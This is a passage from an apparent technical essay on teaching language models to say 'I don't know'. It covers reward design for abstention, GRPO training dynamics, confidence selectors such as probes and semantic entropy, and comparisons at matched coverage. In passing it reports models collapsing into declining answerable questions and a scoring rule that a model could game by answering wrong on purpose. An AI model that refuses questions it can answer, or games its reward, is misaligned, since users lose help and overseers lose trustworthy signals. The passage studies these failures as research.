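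*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that reward modelling gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with an added phrase of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. In the datasets of human choices, people also disliked hedges, but they showed no preference for phrases of certainty. Raters apparently preferred plain answers to emphatic ones. Models trained on human feedback used more phrases of certainty than hedges, while models without that training did the reverse.

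*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a cleaner test, which attached a high confidence score to one copy of a reply and a low score to another. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the reply. The copies were otherwise identical, so the stated confidence must have caused the difference in ratings.

The bias has persisted. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), an unbiased reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All the reward models in the study significantly preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer contained a hedge. A correction to the reward models reduced the bias considerably, so developers needn't accept it as an unavoidable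 result of using human feedback.

These studies measured hedged answers. A bare "I don't know" gives raters even less to like, so they probably score it no higher. Raters have some reason to dislike hedges, because a hedge makes a right answer less useful and they often can't check the facts. But a reward model trained on their ratings also penalizes hedges on wrong answers, where the warning was justified.

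### Giving "I don't know" its own score

The simplest repair is to score declining above a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above a threshold of 0.5. For comparison, they trained other models with a two-way reward that gave −1 for both declining and wrong answers. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of replies to each question and weights each reply by how far its score is above or below the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's scores.

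Suppose a group of eight replies contains one right answer, five wrong answers and two that decline. With the two-way reward, the average is −0.75, so declining is 0.25 below average, just like a wrong answer, and training makes both less likely. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.5, so declining is 0.5 above average and training makes it more likely. If five answers had been right and only one wrong, the average would have been 0.5, and declining would have become less likely. The same scores therefore encourage declining on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourage it on those it usually gets right, without anyone having to label the questions first.

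The table gives Wei and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of factual questions that the model had to answer without looking anything up.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chatbot | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with mistakes relabelled | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
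| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

As the argument about guessing predicts, the two-way reward produced the most right answers and stopped the model from declining. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half compared with the original model and lost only about one right answer per 100 questions. The model trained with it also declined more often on the dataset where the original model did worse. It declined 25% of the questions in Natural Questions, where the original got 44% right, and 76% of those in MuSiQue, where the original got 10.5% right.

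The reward also did better than relabelling the model's mistakes. The model declined to answer about equally often under the two methods, but 60% of the answers were right after training with the three-way reward, compared with 37% after relabelling. This is some of the best evidence for changing the reward instead of the data, although the relabelling was lenient. Wei and colleagues marked a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled replies were wrong, so a question that the model got right even once kept its original answer. The reward may have improved the answers themselves as well as the choice of when to give them.

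Jha and colleagues kept the scores of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but varied the score r for declining. Answering then scores higher on average than declining when p, the probability of being right, is greater than (1 + r)/2. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and another small model, Qwen-3-4B, on four-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option.

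| Score for declining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the score for declining is −0.5, neither model should ever decline, because a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. As that score rises, Qwen gradually loses right answers but avoids many more wrong ones. Granite goes from declining 7% of the questions to 78% and then all of them, though it got 47% right when it could not decline.

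The score for declining can also depend on the question. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate how hard a question is for the model from the share, s, of its attempts in the group that are right. They then add 1 − 2s to the weight that GRPO gives to declining, which ranges from +1 if every attempt was wrong to −1 if every attempt was right. They do this after the comparison with the group average, because a higher reward for declining would raise the average and weaken the push towards rare right answers on hard questions. When they changed the reward directly instead, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

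On AbstentionBench, Pan and colleagues' method beat the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same accuracy. If the two methods were equally good, theirs would still win at least 17 by chance more than a third of the time. They also trained each model only once, on 656 questions, so the improvement may not be real. They mention a method by Wu and colleagues that may be more useful in practice. The user specifies a level of risk t, and declining earns 2t − 1. By the formula above, this puts the threshold at t, which turns Kalai and colleagues' stated threshold into a training reward.

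Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, instead reward a model for declining questions that have no answer, such as one that asks for x² + y without defining y. The model earns 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. On answerable questions, it earns 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining. After training, a model with 3 billion parameters declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, compared with 52.2% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It also got 57.2% of the answerable questions right, up from 48.8%. When trained without the penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined 36.2% of them instead of 20.4% and got only 46.1% right.

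This reward suits defective questions but could make confabulation worse. A question about somebody's birthday has an answer, so a model that doesn't know the date loses a point for admitting it but loses nothing for inventing one. The method also requires every training question to be labeled as answerable or unanswerable.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues have the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

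y − (q − y)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade their predictions. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, the model does best by stating its true chance (q = p), which makes the second term zero. It should also choose the answer most likely to be right, since that maximizes p². With a 70% chance of being right, a model earns 0.49 on average if it states 70% and only 0.40 if it claims certainty.

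Forecasters also use a logarithmic score, which encourages honest confidence just as the Brier score does. But if the reward added the logarithmic score to a point for correctness, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0. A model could then gain by giving wrong answers on purpose. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

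Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary reward). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with the new reward, 46 with the ordinary reward and 40 before training. Some of what the model learned about confidence carried over to new tasks, though a gap of 21 points is still large. The model doesn't abstain, so a user would still have to decide how much confidence is enough.

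### What the reward needs

The reward's effect depends on how often the model already declines. If a model says "I don't know" once in 1,000 replies, a group of eight replies contains at least one such reply with probability 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, so training rarely has one to reward. An even chance of including one would take a group of nearly 700. Raising the score for declining therefore has almost no effect on a model that almost never declines, so the shortage of admitted ignorance in the corpus limits this remedy too.

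Jha and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained Granite on maths problems. Their prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" unless it was certain, but before training it did so only 0.03% of the time. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight replies would contain an example. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 66% of the problems, up from 46%, but it never said "I don't know". On the medical questions, which listed "I don't know" among the options, the same model chose it in 6.6% of its replies before training. If those replies were spread evenly, about 42% of groups would contain one. The subjects differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result resembles the survey finding that people choose "don't know" much more often when it is listed as an answer.

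Fine-tuning on examples before reinforcement learning can teach a model to reply "I don't know", as it did in Jha and colleagues' maths experiments. They fine-tuned Granite on its own mistakes, relabelled with that reply. How often it then declined depended heavily on the score for declining: 44% of the problems at −0.5, 81% at −0.25 and 96% at 0. This earlier fine-tuning can evidently matter as much as the reward. On the medical questions, the model fine-tuned this way declined only 4% to 8% at every score from −0.5 to 0.1, but without the fine-tuning it declined 78% at a score of 0.

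Liang and colleagues' results also show the same limit. Without fine-tuning, their model still learned to decline 65.1% of the unanswerable questions, almost as many as with fine-tuning. But it correctly explained what was missing in only 8.5% of cases, compared with 55.1% with fine-tuning. Before training, the model had declined 9.4% of these questions and given a correct explanation for 0.6%, so there were far more refusals than correct explanations for the reward to strengthen.

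The new reward in TruthRL probably also worked partly because the model had already been trained on examples of declining to answer. Meta had fine-tuned the Llama 3 models on refusals for facts they got wrong, and TruthRL's Llama model already declined about 15% of questions before Wei and colleagues began training it.

The reward also needs an answer key, which a corpus lacks. A key lets the model learn from its own errors instead of copying how other people express doubt. But somebody has to compile the questions and answers, usually from clearly recorded facts, so the training questions are a selected sample, much as forum posts are. Many people ask chatbots whether to change jobs or what is causing a rash, and no key covers those questions. Developers can use human ratings instead, but raters tend to mark down expressions of doubt.

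Even when an answer key exists, another language model often has to decide whether a reply matches it. Kalai and colleagues note that such judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in maths, which weakens the penalty for being wrong. If a judge accepts one wrong answer in five, a penalty meant to make answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence makes it worthwhile above 37.5%, so the model gains by guessing on some questions it will probably get wrong. Pan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge and acknowledge that its mistakes directly affect training.

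### Why answer rates collapse

Like Granite, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to decline everything. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained it and Qwen3-8B on maths problems, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for expressing uncertainty. Qwen, which got about 75% of the test problems right before this training, stayed close to 0% uncertain replies. Llama, which got about 19% right before training, reached 100% uncertain replies when uncertainty earned 0.5 or more.

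GRPO's comparison with the group average helps to explain both results. When most replies to a question are right, the average might be 0.8, so an uncertain reply worth 0.5 is below average and becomes rarer. When most are wrong, the average might be 0.1, so the same reply is far above average and becomes more common. Developers want this for a single question, but a model doesn't learn about each question separately, and a habit it picks up from many easy or many hard questions can spread to the rest.

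Zeng and colleagues' own method calculates the weights for uncertain replies separately and adjusts them to the model's current error rate. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised accuracy on the maths questions the models chose to answer from 76% to 80% for Qwen3-8B and from 20% to 28% for Llama. The answers they gave to general multiple-choice questions were also more reliable, but a combined score that counts lost correct answers fell for both models.

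Che and colleagues explain mathematically why a model can start declining every question and then keep doing so. They treat each reply as beginning with a choice to answer, with probability a, or to decline. Every update to this choice is multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in 1,000. If answering everything loses points on average, the early updates lower a. The model uses much the same internal signal for all questions, so a also falls on the easy ones. Before long, a is so small that the updates almost stop, and the model rarely answers the easy questions, so it has little chance to learn that answering them earns points.

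Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but the usual penalty's pull back towards that model fades just when it is needed to prevent this. Che and colleagues prove that the pull is multiplied by the same a(1 − a). Meanwhile the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart. If the model could learn a separate answer rate for each question, it would instead approach Chow's rule.

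They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of attempting them fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right, so it had kept the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1. The penalties on hard questions had therefore made the model stop attempting easy ones. All three repetitions gave the same result. A 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained only once, also collapsed within ten steps, then began to recover after more than 6,000.

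Jha and colleagues' medical results fit this account well. Answering every question scores higher on average than always saying "I don't know" only if the model's overall accuracy is above the threshold. Granite's accuracy without a don't-know option was 47%, above the thresholds of 25% and 37.5% but below those of 50% and 65%, and its answer rate collapsed only at the two higher thresholds. Qwen's accuracy was 67.5%, above all four, and its answer rate never collapsed. The condition predicts all eight results, though they come from only two models and a small test set.

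More capable models are less likely to collapse into always saying "I don't know", but only if the penalty for wrong answers is modest. Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, would gain from answering everything at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 9, it would have to be right more than 90% of the time to gain. Applications that most need caution would therefore also need the rewards most likely to cause this collapse.

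GRPO can also cancel the developers' chosen penalty. Suppose a wrong answer loses 9 points, and a group of eight contains seven refusals and one wrong answer. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the spread, the wrong answer gets a weight of −2.65. A right answer earning 1 point in its place would get +2.65. The two weights are equal in size, as if the penalty were 1 point. A model that is right 60% of the time would therefore learn to answer more often, even though each answer loses 3 points on average under the intended rule. Che and colleagues show that this happens whenever answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one.

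TruthRL avoided both problems, at least in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Its penalty is already 1, so this effect of GRPO leaves the penalty unchanged. Che and colleagues also suggest that its training questions were easy enough that answering all of them wouldn't lose points, perhaps because the model could consult documents.

But developers may have little control over how often such a model declines. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, retrained three models with TruthRL's method and set the reward for declining at −0.5, 0 or 0.5, which should put the confidence threshold for answering at 25%, 50% or 75%. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered 79%, 78% and 77% of one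 set of trivia questions. In the ninth, the share varied by 7 points but in the wrong direction, with the model answering more often when declining earned more.

In Jha and colleagues' experiments, a small change in the reward could make a model stop answering. Here a large change did almost nothing, possibly because these models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most questions, so few questions fell between the thresholds. These results mean a developer can't rely on adjusting the reward and retraining to make a model more cautious.

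Che and colleagues recommend removing the option to decline from training. The model instead answers every training question and learns to report its confidence under a reward much like Damani and colleagues'. It declines only in use, when its confidence is below a threshold that the developer sets. They give correctness twice the weight of the Brier score, because equal weights barely reward a model for improving on questions it nearly always gets wrong. On the same mixture of questions, the share that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small classifier read the model's confidence from its internal state, rather than from a statement in words, and the developer could change the threshold without retraining.

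## The third view: let a separate check decide, and a comparison of all three

Che and colleagues recommend that the model answer every training question and decline only when in use, which already takes the decision to abstain out of training. The third view extends this to any model. Developers train the model only to answer well, and a separate selector scores each finished answer. If the score is below a threshold, the user sees "I don't know" instead.

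The main advantage of a separate check is that a developer can make a model more or less cautious by changing one number, the threshold. A quiz app and a pharmacy could use the same model with different thresholds. Retraining gives much cruder control. Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind R-Tuning) found that raising TruthRL's score for declining from −1 to −0.9 made a model decline far more often, while raising it further changed little. Instructions are unreliable too. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that in one experiment GPT-4o declined 47% of questions, although its instructions set the threshold at only 10%.

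A selector also works when the training text rarely admits ignorance, because a program supplies the words "I don't know" instead of the model. The model's answer rate can't collapse during training, since training gives it no option to decline. The model still generates the answers that the selector withholds, so lowering the threshold can recover them.

### Signals of confidence

All this depends on a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The scores don't need to be calibrated if the developer only wants to show, say, the most promising 60% of answers, but they do if the developer wants a threshold of 0.75 to mean a 75% chance of being right.

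The score that takes the least computation is the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer, usually averaged on a logarithmic scale. It requires no extra text, but it mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing. When asked for the capital of France, a model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which lowers the score even though both answers give the same fact. Word probabilities still seem to work better on short questions than asking the model to state its confidence as a number. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports AUROCs on SimpleQA and the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro of 0.62 to 0.80 for word probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

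A second method shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" rather than "False". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The larger models judged their answers better, and they did better still when first shown several of their other attempts at the question. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The predictions were good on the kinds of question used in training, but poorly calibrated on others.

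Agreement among repeated answers is the basis of semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed to catch confabulations. The selector draws about ten answers to the same question and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then computes

entropy = −Σ p ln p,

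where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, however differently the model words them. Groups of seven, two and one give 0.80, and ten different answers give 2.30. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model sometimes named the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D, which is not.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, while word probabilities, P(True) and a trained classifier all scored about 0.69. It needs no examples of right and wrong answers, but the model must generate ten extra answers to every question. The grouping can also go wrong. One model looked uncertain about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service because some of its answers gave the full date and others only the year.

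A more serious weakness is that semantic entropy is 0 when a model gives the same false answer ten times. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat with confidence. The AUROC was 0.58, little better than chance.

On the same questions, probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer. Developers train it on answers they have already marked right or wrong. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that a probe works best when it reads the model's activity at the exact answer, such as at "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions answered by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, a probe at that point had an AUROC of 0.85, compared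 with 0.71 at the end of the reply and about 0.75 for the best versions of word probabilities and P(True).

Orgad and colleagues also had the model answer each question 30 times and let the probe choose among the answers. This raised accuracy, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points, mainly on questions where the model showed no consistent preference for the right answer. The model's activity therefore contains information about correctness that its ordinary reply doesn't use. But *PARALLAX* (2026), a test of 22 detection methods on 12 models, warns that a probe may score well on a test set only by picking up the wording of the prompt. It compares each method with a control based on the text alone.

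### Risk at the same coverage

Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% it was surest of. Zhang and colleagues use this example to argue that comparisons of abstention methods should hold coverage fixed. This is easy with a selector. If a model trained to abstain answers 60% of the questions, the researcher sets the selector's threshold so that it also releases answers to 60%, then compares the two risks.

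At a given coverage, a method can lower risk in only two ways. It can give better answers, or it can be better at choosing which ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate these with an exact formula:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here c is coverage, r(c) is the risk at that coverage, and r₀ is the share of all questions that the starting model gets wrong when it answers everything. G_ans, the answering ability, is the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of right ones it spoils, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of declined questions that the starting model got wrong. The risk equals the number of errors the starting model made, minus the net corrections and the errors it made on declined questions, all divided by the number of questions answered.

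Suppose the starting model gets 50 of 100 questions right. A selector withholds 40 of its answers, 34 of them wrong, so G_dis is 34/40, or 85%. That leaves 16 errors among 60 answers, a risk of 26.7%. A second model, trained to abstain, also declines 40 questions, 34 of which the starting model got wrong. Training also corrected four of the remaining answers and made one correct answer wrong, so G_ans is 3/60, or 5%. The second model therefore makes 13 errors in 60 answers, a risk of 21.7%. This lower risk can make it look better at abstaining, but it comes from the improved answers, and the model is no better than the selector at choosing which questions to decline.

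This is close to what Zhang and colleagues found when they compared TruthRL, which rewards declining to answer more than answering wrongly, with selectors applied to the same starting models. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of factual questions, and the averages below cover all nine combinations.

| Who decides what to decline | Declined questions the starting model had got wrong |
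|---|---|
| Selector using word probabilities | 59.5% |
| Selector using P(True) | 74.8% |
| Selector using semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

TruthRL and semantic entropy were about equally good at distinguishing questions the model would get wrong from those it would get right. TruthRL's lower risk came from its answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1 percentage points. The percentages in the table make every method look better than it is, because declining at random also catches errors. By the formula, the starting models got about 55% of the questions wrong on average, so declining at random would have scored about 55%. Word probabilities scored only slightly higher.

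The formula also scores TruthRL's decisions using the starting model's answers. If TruthRL declines a question that the starting model got right but TruthRL would get wrong, the decision counts against it. The near tie is good evidence that a selector can match what TruthRL learns about declining, but it doesn't measure exactly what TruthRL would have answered. Zhang and colleagues note a parallel with a 2023 finding by Feng and colleagues that classifiers trained to reject difficult inputs could owe their advantage to classifying better, without choosing any better which inputs to reject.

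### All three remedies on the same questions

If better answers explain the advantage, a selector should do as well once its model has had similar training. Zhang and colleagues first trained each model with the same two-way reward that Wei and colleagues had used for comparison, then added a selector that can withhold the guesses this reward encourages. They call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select".

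They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, which changes the training data to teach a model to mark its answers as sure or unsure, and with TruthRL and UCPO, which change the training objective. All the methods started from the same models and used the same training questions. Each row of the table shows average risk at the coverage of that row's method. The TruthRL row averages three versions that give different scores for declining to answer. Both selectors use a probe.

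| Method | Average coverage | Its own risk | Selector on the starting model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 41% | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

TAPS's average risk was 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's, 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. A selector on the untrained starting model also beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but did about 4 points worse than TruthRL.

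The three gaps can't be subtracted from one another, because each was measured at a different coverage, and risk normally rises as a model answers more of the questions it is unsure about. The 6.6-point difference between TruthRL and R-Tuning therefore doesn't show that TruthRL is better by that amount. Coverage differs even more in individual cases than in the averages. On PopQA with Qwen3-8B, UCPO answered 41% of the questions and TruthRL about 20%.

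The result against TruthRL is also much less secure than the others. Against R-Tuning and UCPO, TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of 18 comparisons. Against TruthRL, it had the lower risk in 17 of 27, including all nine with Qwen3-8B, where its average advantage was 5 points. With the other two models, it had the lower risk in only 8 of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. Qwen3-8B may have behaved differently because it was the only one of the three built to reason at length before answering, but one model isn't enough to establish that.

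R-Tuning may not be the best representative of the first view. Zhang and colleagues used a version that trains the model on the correct answers to questions it got wrong, and they went through the training set four times, so the model may have lost accuracy in the way Gekhman and colleagues found. A fairer test would include a version that replaces those answers with "I don't know".

Accuracy training reduced the selector's risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average, although it often made the model's own confidence signals less informative. The loss was largest in Llama, where word probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy all became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe stayed more informative because the researchers fitted a new one after training. Probes therefore go out of date when the model changes, as "I don't know" labels do, but refitting a small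 classifier takes much less compute than fine-tuning the whole model again.

A language model judged the answers in these tests. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 of its judgments with human ones and found 91% agreement. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, the model had rejected a correct answer, which suggests that the true risks are somewhat lower than the reported ones.

Developers can also combine the remedies. Zhang and colleagues used a probe to check the answers of a Qwen3-8B model trained with TruthRL, and the combination sometimes did better than TAPS at low coverage. But its coverage could never exceed TruthRL's, because the probe could only withhold answers, not supply them where the model had already declined.

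### Training the selector

P(True) relies on a judgement that the model was not specifically trained to make. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a selector trained to make that judgement would do better. Qwen3-14B gave four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict which of these 8,000 answers were right, leaving the answering model unchanged. They compared this selector with the original model's P(True), calibrated on 500 other questions.

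They set thresholds of 65% and 85%. On TriviaQA, the learned selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of given answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%.

| Questions and threshold | Calibrated P(True): answered / wrong | Learned selector: answered / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 65% | 40% / 23% | 41% / 16% |
| TriviaQA, 85% | 0.1% / 0% | 21% / 11% |
| NQ-Open, 65% | 21% / 63% | 15% / 46% |
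| NQ-Open, 85% | 0.2% / 100% | 4% / 34% |

At the lower threshold, the learned selector released about as many trivia answers as P(True), with fewer errors. Almost all the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where P(True) released only two of 2,000 answers. Both selectors were given the same answers, so the improvement must come from better selection. More labelled examples alone don't explain it, since readjusting P(True) with the same 8,000 labels brought no improvement.

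NQ-Open contains questions people typed into Google. The selector was trained only on TriviaQA and was overconfident on these questions. At a threshold of 65%, answering improves the score only if fewer than 35% of the answers are wrong, but 46% were. At 85%, fewer than 15% must be wrong, but 34% were. Always saying "I don't know" would have scored better overall. Part of the shortfall came from strict marking, which rejected some correct answers because their wording didn't match the answer key. After Terven and colleagues corrected a sample of the marks, the selector's score was still slightly below zero, but too close to rule out a small benefit.

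The same researchers also tried to train Qwen3-14B itself to abstain, using four variants of reinforcement learning with three runs each. The results were inconclusive because the differences between variants changed direction from one run to another. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage on the trivia questions by only about 2 points in the two variants trained with several thresholds. This was a weak test of the second view because it used only 504 training questions and did not first fine-tune the model on admissions of ignorance. The twelve runs still took 23.7 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for three training runs of the selector.

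### Stopping partway through reasoning

A selector that waits for a finished answer can waste computation, because models that reason at length may write thousands of words before reaching a wrong result, and wrong attempts tend to be longer than right ones. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, April 2026) proposes checking the attempt as it develops and stopping once success looks too unlikely.

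Davidov and colleagues trained a probe to estimate, after every token, the chance that the final answer would be right. They trained it on complete attempts at maths problems, labelling every token in an attempt 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The developer sets a value for stopping, such as 0.3 if handing the problem to a person is worth 30% as much as a right answer. The model stops if the estimated chance of success falls below that value. Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the estimates were perfect, this rule could never do worse than finishing every attempt. It can still do worse than a check at a fixed later point, because some attempts recover after a bad start.

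The advantage was largest on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, solved 16% of them when it attempted all of them. When the researchers set the rule to abandon 90% of the problems, the model got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided before starting or at a fixed point. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for maths solved 43% without abstention, 91% of the remaining problems with the rule, and 75% with the best alternative. The rule also did better at lower rates of abstention, which matters because few users would accept a system that gives up on nine problems out of ten. On average, it stopped within the first half of the attempt.

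The probes transferred well between OlympiadBench and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, even though the two differ greatly in difficulty. But both are maths, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than a test on a new subject would be. A selector for maths can also use signs of error from many steps of reasoning, whereas a short answer about somebody's birthday provides very few.

### New kinds of question and larger models

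The failure on NQ-Open fits a wider pattern. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance, but they rarely did better than word probabilities, which need no training. The probes transferred best between tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts from different sources. Farquhar and colleagues also found that their trained classifier got worse on unfamiliar data. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from labelled examples.

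Recalibrating a selector for each new use solves only part of the problem. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured how many questions models could answer in African languages without exceeding their error rate in English. The number was lower than in English, and recalibrating the scores for each language didn't restore it. Recalibration changes what a score of 0.8 means but keeps the answers in the same order, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does. Users who write in those languages would get either more refusals or more errors, and using a single threshold for everyone hides this.

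The main comparisons used models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, but some of the signals also work in larger models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applied probes to models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improved with size. Probes require access to a model's internal activity, so a company that builds on another firm's closed model may have to rely on repeated answers or stated confidence.

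Stated confidence is still unreliable in recent leading models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six labs, found that when the evidence was buried, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. A provisional correction of the scoring reduced this to about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100, which gives a selector little basis for choosing which answers to keep, while Fable 5's ratings were more spread out. These results are not evidence against training a strong model for accuracy and then fitting a probe, but Zhang and colleagues leave testing that approach on larger models to future work.

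### Long answers

A selector works well for a short question, because there is only one answer to show or withhold. But a biography may contain fifty claims, and it makes little sense to withhold them all because one date is doubtful. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) found that abstention did badly on five tests of long answers because refusing outright made the replies much less helpful.

A separate check can test each claim. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. They split the text into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed semantic entropy over new answers to those questions. This method found false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true, but it requires many extra answers for a single paragraph. Probes are faster because they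 can flag an invented name as the model writes it. *Real-Time Detection* trained its probes only on invented names and similar details, yet they also detected wrong answers to maths problems.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, make doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. A model unsure that Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897 can still write that she was born in 1897. The model breaks its text into claims, rates its confidence in each, and writes several less specific versions of the doubtful ones. For each doubtful claim, the method keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold.

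Goren and colleagues measure how much information a text retains, based on how far each claim narrows down the possibilities, so that they can compare methods at the same coverage. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting it would keep none. On biographies by GPT-5.2, replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones instead of deleting them reduced the area under the curve of risk against coverage by 36%. Across five models, it also gave an average risk 11 to 20 points lower at matched coverage than methods that had the model revise, verify or combine its own drafts.

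Goren and colleagues found that stated confidence worked better than word probabilities or P(True) for this purpose, the reverse of the result on short questions. The best signal seems to depend on the task, so developers need to test the signals on the kind of text their system writes. False claims that the model rates highly still pass through unchanged.

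## Whether text about other people's ignorance can teach a model about its own

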